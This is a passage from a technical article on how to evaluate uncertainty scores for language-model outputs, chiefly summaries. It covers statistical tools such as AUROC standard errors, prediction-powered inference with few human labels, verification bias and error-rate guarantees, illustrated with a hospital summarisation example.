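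For summaries, the most useful of these tests is probably comparing the scores of equivalent outputs. "Nine people dropped out because of dizziness" and "Dizziness led nine people to leave the trial" should get the same uncertainty score. If sentences copied from the source consistently get lower uncertainty than accurate paraphrases of them, the method is partly measuring copying. A researcher could check this on thousands of documents without judging which summaries are good.

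Making sure that the two versions mean the same thing is difficult. Matta and colleagues use a language model to group equivalent short answers, but longer texts have many more places where the meaning could change slightly. Single sentences rewritten under human supervision would be safer than whole summaries. Even then, a method that gives both versions the same score might miss the same errors in both.

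### Stated uncertainty and the model's own answers

A numerical uncertainty score doesn't show what a model is uncertain about. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) studies statements that express uncertainty in words, such as "most likely Edmund Barton, but it could also be Andrew Fisher", and measures whether they match the answers the model gives when sampled many times. Ideally, such a statement would be as useful for predicting the model's next answer as 50 of its earlier answers.

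Their measure uses a fill-in-the-blank task. They take a new answer from the model, such as "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund Barton was elected in 1901", and hide one word. A second language model guesses the word twice, once after reading the statement and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The score is the average distance between the two sets of guesses,

$$m=\mathbb{E}\Big[W_1\big(p(b_i\mid q,s,b_{-i}),\;p(b_i\mid q,a_{1:50},b_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

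where $q$ is the question, $s$ the statement, $a_{1:50}$ the sampled answers, $b_i$ the hidden word and $b_{-i}$ the rest of the new answer. $W_1$ measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

In the paper's example, the second model gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 after reading the statement and 0.78 after reading the samples. The runner-up gets 0.28 and 0.18, respectively. If any two different words count as equally far apart, about 0.10 of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A lower score is better, and a statement that conveyed the same information as the samples would score 0. The full version repeats this for 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset, which takes 67 minutes on eight data-centre graphics processors.

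The 20 models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested couldn't accurately describe the range of answers they might give. Prompting, reasoning and additional training didn't solve the problem. The models' descriptions had the right form but mentioned possibilities that had little to do with their answers. The models did much better when the researchers sampled several answers from them and gave these back to them to summarise.

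A good SelfReflect score doesn't mean that an answer is correct. If a model always answers that the capital of France is Rome, and its output describes that answer as certain, the description matches its answers perfectly. The score measures a form of what Liang and colleagues call faithfulness, a model's consistency with itself. It also depends on a second language model, though that model only has to fill in a word, not decide what is true.

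The tests cover question answering. A similar statement could help in a summary, for example "most versions give the number of dropouts as nine, but some give nineteen", because it would tell a reader what to check. The measure would be harder to apply, though, because fifty summaries of a long report will mention many different facts, and a statement that captured them all would have to list these harmless differences along with the doubtful number. Asking about one claim at a time would avoid this, but the researcher would then have to choose the claims.

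### What would count as evidence of transfer

Amit and colleagues found that models that are accurate on SALT also tend to do well on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.85. This shows that SALT measures general ability to some extent, but not that an uncertainty method that works on SALT will work elsewhere.

To answer that question, they ranked the token-probability scores on SALT and again on other benchmarks. For AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the correlation with the SALT ranking was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for calibration when they used whole lines. Agreement was weaker for single units, and weak in general for MMLU-Pro. Agreement also depended on how they converted the scores into probabilities.

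These correlations rest on eight scores, all computed from the same token probabilities. Two of them, perplexity and its logarithm, always rank outputs in the same order. With eight scores, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. More importantly, AIME and MMLU-Pro also have exact answers. Agreement between SALT and AIME is therefore evidence of transfer between tasks with exact answers, and the poor agreement with MMLU-Pro suggests that even that transfer is unreliable.

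To show that results transfer to summaries, a study would need to test the same uncertainty methods on the same models for both kinds of task, with trustworthy labels for the summaries. It should include some methods that compare samples, because their performance could drop the most when several outputs can be right. Testing more methods would also make it easier to detect whether the rankings on the two tasks are related. With five methods, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be significant at the 5% level, while with 20 a rank correlation of 0.45 would be enough.

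The correlation between method rankings on SALT and on news summaries should be compared with the correlation between rankings on two kinds of summary, such as news and meeting summaries. A correlation of 0.5 between SALT and news summaries is as good as one could expect if the two kinds of summary also correlate at only 0.5, but poor if they correlate at 0.9. Researchers should also report the AUROC values, since a method can rank first on both tasks and still be too weak to use on one of them. Calibration needs its own check on summaries because, as Matta and colleagues point out, a method can be calibrated on one set of inputs and badly wrong on part of that set.

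An easier experiment could show where transfer fails. In SALT's word-collection task, the model has to list every colour in a passage in order. A researcher could change the instruction to "list any five colours from the passage" and count each colour as correct if the passage contains it. The labels would still be exact, but samples could differ without being wrong. Another version could ask the model to write a sentence in its own words that gives the colours. If a method's AUROC fell when the model could choose colours but not when it could reword the answer, selection would be the problem, and the method's results on the original task would be a poor guide to how it performs on summaries.

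## Planning a test with few human labels

Neither exact tasks nor automatic judges can fully replace people who read the summaries, so a sound test needs at least some human labels. These take a long time to collect. At the pace of the linguists in TofuEval, three annotators would need a total of 360 hours to label 200 summaries.

### Decisions to make before labelling

Suppose a hospital has a model write 5,000 summaries of patient records a month, and its staff have time to check 1,000 of them, chosen by uncertainty score. Stating this use at the start settles much of the test's design. The test has to compare summaries of different records, and the most important result is the number of errors left in the 4,000 unchecked summaries.

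The researchers then choose one definition of "correct", for example that the record supports every statement in the summary. Omissions may matter just as much to a doctor, but they need their own label and result. Trying the labelling instructions on 20 summaries outside the test set will reveal most of the unclear cases.

Researchers should label a random sample of the 5,000 summaries. Picking difficult ones, as Bao and colleagues did for FaithBench, finds more errors per hour of labelling, but the results no longer represent the hospital's summaries as a whole. If some patients have several summaries, researchers should sample patients rather than individual summaries, for the same reason that they resample whole texts when they test claims.

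Annotators should see the record and the summary but not the uncertainty score or a judge's verdict. An annotator who knows that the software flagged a summary will probably look harder for errors and find more of them, which makes the uncertainty method look better than it is. At least two people should label each summary independently, since even trained annotators often disagree, and a third can settle the differences. Some cases will stay ambiguous. If 30 summaries contain clear errors and 10 are ambiguous, researchers can compute the results twice, counting the ambiguous ones first as correct and then as incorrect.

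Before seeing any results, researchers should write down the uncertainty methods and their settings, the statistic, any cut-off, the share of summaries to withhold and the main comparison. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a method's measured performance can improve when researchers choose the correctness function afterwards. Testing many methods creates a similar problem. Ten equally good methods make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

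The test also needs baselines. With 30 errors among 200 summaries, a random ranking's AUROC will fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, so an AUROC of 0.58 doesn't show that a method works. A length-only baseline takes almost no computation. Santilli and colleagues used one to expose biased scorers, but it is also useful with human labels. If length predicts the errors that people find, it is a real warning sign, and a method that needs ten extra samples per summary should predict them better than length does.

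### How precise 200 labels are

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. With $n_I$ incorrect summaries, $n_C$ correct ones and an AUROC of $A$,

$$SE^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_I-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_I\,n_C}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random incorrect summaries both have higher uncertainty than one random correct summary. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random incorrect summary has higher uncertainty than both of two random correct ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate $Q_1$ by $A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2$ by $2A^2/(1+A)$.

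Suppose 30 of 200 summaries contain errors and the AUROC is 0.75. Then $Q_1$ is 0.6 and $Q_2$ is about 0.643, so

$$SE^2=\frac{0.1875+29\times0.0375+169\times0.0804}{30\times170}\approx0.0029,$$

and the standard error is about 0.054. The 95% interval is 0.75 plus or minus 0.11, or roughly 0.64 to 0.86. At the bottom of that range the method is barely useful, and at the top it is better than most published results on summaries.

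| Labelled summaries | With errors | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.091 | ±0.18 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.054 | ±0.11 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.034 | ±0.07 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.052 | ±0.10 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.024 | ±0.05 |

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors in the sample than on the number of labels. Adding 800 correct summaries to the sample with 30 errors lowers the standard error only from 0.054 to 0.052. If only 5% of summaries contain errors, 200 labels will yield about ten errors, too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.65 from chance.

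### Comparing two methods on the same summaries

Suppose a second method scores the same 200 summaries and gets an AUROC of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.78. The two intervals overlap a great deal, and a reader might conclude that the test can't separate the methods. But both AUROCs depend on the same 30 errors. If the sample happens to include several obvious mistakes, both figures will be too high, and the difference between them will change much less. The standard error of the difference is

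$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1SE_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples. Two unrelated samples would have an $r$ of 0, and the difference of 0.08 would have an interval of ±0.15. With the same summaries and an $r$ of 0.8, which is plausible for two methods based on token probabilities, the interval is ±0.07 and no longer includes zero. Researchers don't need to know $r$ in advance, because resampling the summaries, as with whole texts in a claim-level test, gives the interval for the difference directly.

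Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found a similar advantage when comparing the average quality of translation systems. On the six translation datasets they tested, using the same source texts for both systems was generally better than using different ones. In theory, it can be better or worse, depending on how the scores vary together.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

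A judge can label all 5,000 summaries cheaply, but its error rate may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure how wrong it is. Suppose the judge finds errors in 12% of the 5,000 summaries. On 200 random summaries, people find errors in 15% and the judge in 11%. The judge's rate is therefore 4 percentage points too low on the sample, and adding those 4 points to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write this as

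$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the judge's label, $y$ the human label, $N$ the number of summaries with only a judge's label and $n$ the number that people have labelled too. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

With 5,000 judge labels the second term is tiny, so the width depends mostly on how often the judge and the people disagree on individual summaries. The same rates of 15% and 11% can come from a good judge or a poor one:

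| Judge's results on the 200 summaries | People only | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 18 of 30 errors, 4 false alarms | 15% ± 4.9 | 16% ± 4.0 | 15.7% ± 3.8 |
| Finds 10 of 30 errors, 12 false alarms | 15% ± 4.9 | 16% ± 5.6 | 15.3% ± 4.7 |

The judge alone would give 12% ± 0.9, a narrow interval that excludes the 15% people found. With the poor judge, the plain correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, $\lambda$, which is estimated from the data and leaves only the human labels when it is 0. In this example the tuned estimate is $15\%+\lambda(12\%-11\%)$, with a $\lambda$ of 0.72 for the good judge and 0.33 for the poor one.

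The method assumes that the 200 summaries and the 5,000 come from the same distribution. If the 200 all came from one ward, the judge's mistakes on them might not resemble its mistakes elsewhere. The method also assumes that nobody fitted the judge to the 200 human labels. If researchers reword the prompt until the judge matches those labels, the gap between the judge and the annotators will shrink more on those summaries than on the rest. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a simulation of this kind of reuse with 200 labels, in which 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. The corrected figure estimates what the annotators would have found in all the summaries, so it doesn't account for errors they would miss.

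The formula for the interval is also unreliable with too few labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because corrections of this kind became unstable with fewer. However, it estimated regression coefficients, which are harder to estimate than a percentage. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and an R package for calculating how many human labels a planned study needs.

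*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labellers instead of using human labels. This method requires the labellers' errors to be independent once the analysis accounts for known features of each text. Labellers that all overlook the same subtle misreading would violate that condition. The paper recommends correction with human labels where researchers can collect them.

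An AUROC is not an average over single summaries, so the formula above doesn't cover it. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the idea to AUROC and to true and false positive rates. In terms of summaries, their estimate is

$$\hat A=A_{\text{people}}+\omega\,\big(A_{\text{judge, all}}-A_{\text{judge, sample}}\big).$$

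Suppose an uncertainty method has an AUROC of 0.75 with human labels on 200 summaries. With the judge's labels, its AUROC is 0.70 on those 200 summaries and 0.66 on the full set. The sample therefore seems slightly easier for the method than the full set, and a weight $\omega$ of 0.5 lowers the estimate by half the 0.04 difference, to 0.73. The judge may share a bias with the method, such as a tendency to reject long summaries, but that bias affects both judge-based AUROCs and cancels out on average. In large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as the one from human labels alone. With only 30 errors, researchers should check the interval by simulation before relying on it.

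### How much labelling a judge can save

For an average such as an error rate, the possible saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's labels and the human ones. However many summaries the judge labels, it can't make the human sample worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size. The good judge in the table has a $\rho^2$ of 0.43, so 200 human labels are worth at most about 350. Put the other way, it saves at most 43% of the labels.

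Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels. In their calculations from real benchmark results, the best possible gain was often much smaller. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also cite earlier work in which correcting older automatic metrics in this way improved efficiency by only about 10%.

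A judge that often agrees with people may still save few labels. If 85% of summaries are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 85% of the time and saves no labels. The problem is worst for strong models. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries are unfaithful and a judge has the same error rates as FaithJudge on FaithBench. The judge would agree with people on 87% of summaries, but $\rho^2$ would be only 0.16, so it would save at most 16% of the labels.

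Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit may not hold where checking an output is much easier than producing it, or where plenty of data is available to train a specialised checker. Checking a short summary for wrong numbers may be such a task. Their proof covers average scores under simple random sampling, so the saving for an AUROC has to be measured separately.

Gao and colleagues use the same relation to choose a scorer. They compute the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences for each pair of systems, then average over the pairs. A result of 0.4 means the scorer saves about 40% of the labels needed to compare two systems. Squaring discards the sign, so even a scorer that tends to give worse outputs higher scores can save labels, as long as researchers use it only for correction, alongside human labels.

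### The bias from checking only flagged summaries

Many organisations already have human verdicts on the summaries that a judge flagged, but using only these as test data misses the errors in summaries that the judge passed. Suppose the good judge from the table flags 600 of the 5,000 summaries and people check all 600. In the random sample, 18 of 22 flags were right, so at that rate people will confirm about 491 errors. If the hospital treats the 4,400 unchecked summaries as correct, it will report an error rate of 9.8%. But in the random sample, people also found errors in 12 of the 178 summaries that the judge had passed. That rate implies almost 300 more errors among the 4,400, and an overall error rate of nearly 16%.

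Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and it also distorts comparisons between uncertainty methods. The data contain only errors that the judge could detect, so methods that find the same kinds of error will look good. A method that finds errors the judge missed will seem to raise false alarms. The same bias arises if people check only summaries with high uncertainty scores, because errors in summaries with low scores never enter the data. In both cases, collecting more verdicts on flagged summaries doesn't correct the bias.

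The basic correction that Zou and colleagues describe assumes that summaries are chosen for human labelling independently of their content and quality. Checking only flagged summaries violates this assumption. A hospital can still check flagged summaries more often if every summary has a known chance of selection. For example, it could check 100 of the 600 flagged summaries and 100 of the 4,400 others, chosen at random within each group. Each checked summary would then count as six in the flagged group and 44 in the other. This sample would contain almost three times as many errors as a simple random sample of the same size. However, each error found among the unflagged summaries would count as 44, so finding one more or one fewer can noticeably change the result.

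### Error rates, reviewer time and costs

An AUROC of 0.75 doesn't tell the hospital what it will gain. If 15% of the summaries contain errors and the uncertainty scores are normally distributed, the results would be roughly as follows. The costs in the last two columns are averages per summary, counting an error that reaches a reader as 1 and a human check as either 0.1 or 0.2:

| Summaries withheld for checking | Error rate among those kept | Cost if a check costs 0.1 | Cost if a check costs 0.2 |
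|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 62% | 5% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| All | – | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Checking the 1,000 most uncertain summaries would lower the error rate among the rest from 15% to 10%. To reach 5%, the staff would have to check about 3,100.

The 1,000 checks would find about 350 errors, and random checking would take about 2,330 checks to find as many. At ten minutes per check, using the uncertainty score would save roughly 220 hours. A real test should time the reviewers, because the summaries with high scores may also be the longest and slowest to check. It should also record how many errors the reviewers miss.

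The best share to withhold depends on the price of a check. Let $\gamma$ be that price, $\phi$ the share of summaries kept and $R$ the error rate among them. The average cost is then

$$R\phi+\gamma(1-\phi).$$

If the uncertainty score $u$ is a calibrated probability of error, the best rule is to withhold a summary when $u$ is above $\gamma$, because keeping it has an expected loss of $u$. A ranking alone isn't enough to apply this rule.

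Developers of a method often don't know what a check will cost its users. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, therefore average the cost of following this rule over all values of $\gamma$. The number $n$ in the name of their metric sets how much weight each value gets. For free text, when $n$ is 1, a correct output with uncertainty $u$ costs $u^2$ and a wrong one costs $1+(1-u)^2$. Averaged over outputs, this equals the error rate plus the Brier score, so it counts both bad outputs and misleading confidence. When $n$ is 0, a correct output costs $u$ and a wrong one costs $u-\ln u$. A wrong output then costs about 1.2 if its uncertainty is 0.5, but about 4.6 if its uncertainty is 0.01. They recommend this version where accepting a wrong output would have severe consequences.

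They tested the metrics on classification and on 455 trivia questions, not on summaries, and labelled the trivia answers by hand because automatic labels were often wrong. Ranking statistics can mislead because they ignore calibration. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sequence probability and stated confidence had almost the same area under the curve of error rate against share of answers kept (0.025 and 0.024, where lower is better). But under the new metric, which penalises stated confidence for its poor calibration, their costs were 0.272 and 0.462 with $n$ set to 0.

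Estienne and colleagues also warn against comparing AUROCs across systems that produce different outputs, since one system's errors may just be easier to spot. Their metrics avoid this problem by scoring outputs and uncertainty together, but they require scores that work as probabilities, so a tester would first have to convert semantic entropy or perplexity. Estienne and colleagues say the metrics may not suit a user who plans to find the best threshold by experiment and doesn't need probabilities.

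### Promising a maximum error rate

Some methods also guarantee that the error rate among kept outputs will stay below a chosen limit. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) does this with a labelled sample. It keeps the outputs whose uncertainty is below a threshold and counts the errors among them. From that count it computes an upper bound on the true error rate, using Clopper and Pearson's exact method for proportions (1934). It then chooses the highest threshold whose bound stays within the limit.

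Suppose the hospital tries a threshold that keeps 100 of its 200 labelled summaries, and 6 of those contain errors. The observed error rate is 6%, but the 95% upper bound is 11.5%, so the hospital could promise a rate below 12% but not below 10%. Even if none of the kept summaries contained an error, the hospital would need to keep 59 to promise a rate below 5% and 299 to promise one below 1%, so it can't make the 1% promise with 200 labels, however good the uncertainty method is.

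Trying many thresholds and picking a favourable one would invalidate the bound. *COIN* avoids this by requiring every lower threshold to pass as well. Taken literally, this rule would fail at once, because a threshold that keeps a single correct summary has an upper bound of 95%. Researchers therefore need to fix a starting threshold that keeps enough summaries, then raise it until the bound exceeds the limit. They should also choose the uncertainty method using separate data.

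Conformal selection has a similar goal. It compares each new output with the labelled sample and computes a p-value, which is small if few of the wrong outputs in the sample looked as trustworthy as the new one. A standard multiple-testing procedure then selects the outputs to keep, so that the expected share of wrong ones stays below the limit. This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, whereas *COIN* limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is too high. Wang and colleagues report that *COIN* kept more correct answers than conformal selection in their tests, which covered questions about text and images but no summaries.

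Both promises apply only to errors as the labels define them. If a judge labelled the sample, the method limits how often that judge would reject a kept summary. Suppose the hospital uses judge labels for all 5,000 summaries, and the judge finds errors in 3% of the 2,500 that the hospital keeps. The upper bound is about 3.6%, so the hospital might promise a rate below 4% even if people would find errors in 6%. More judge labels would only bring the bound closer to the judge's rate, not the rate people would find. If the labels cover only faithfulness, a kept summary that omits a diagnosis does not count as an error.

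The promise also assumes that future summaries come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new summarisation model, a changed prompt or records from another department would require a new labelled sample. A poor uncertainty method can sometimes meet the limit by withholding nearly all summaries, so researchers should report both the promised error rate and the share of summaries kept.
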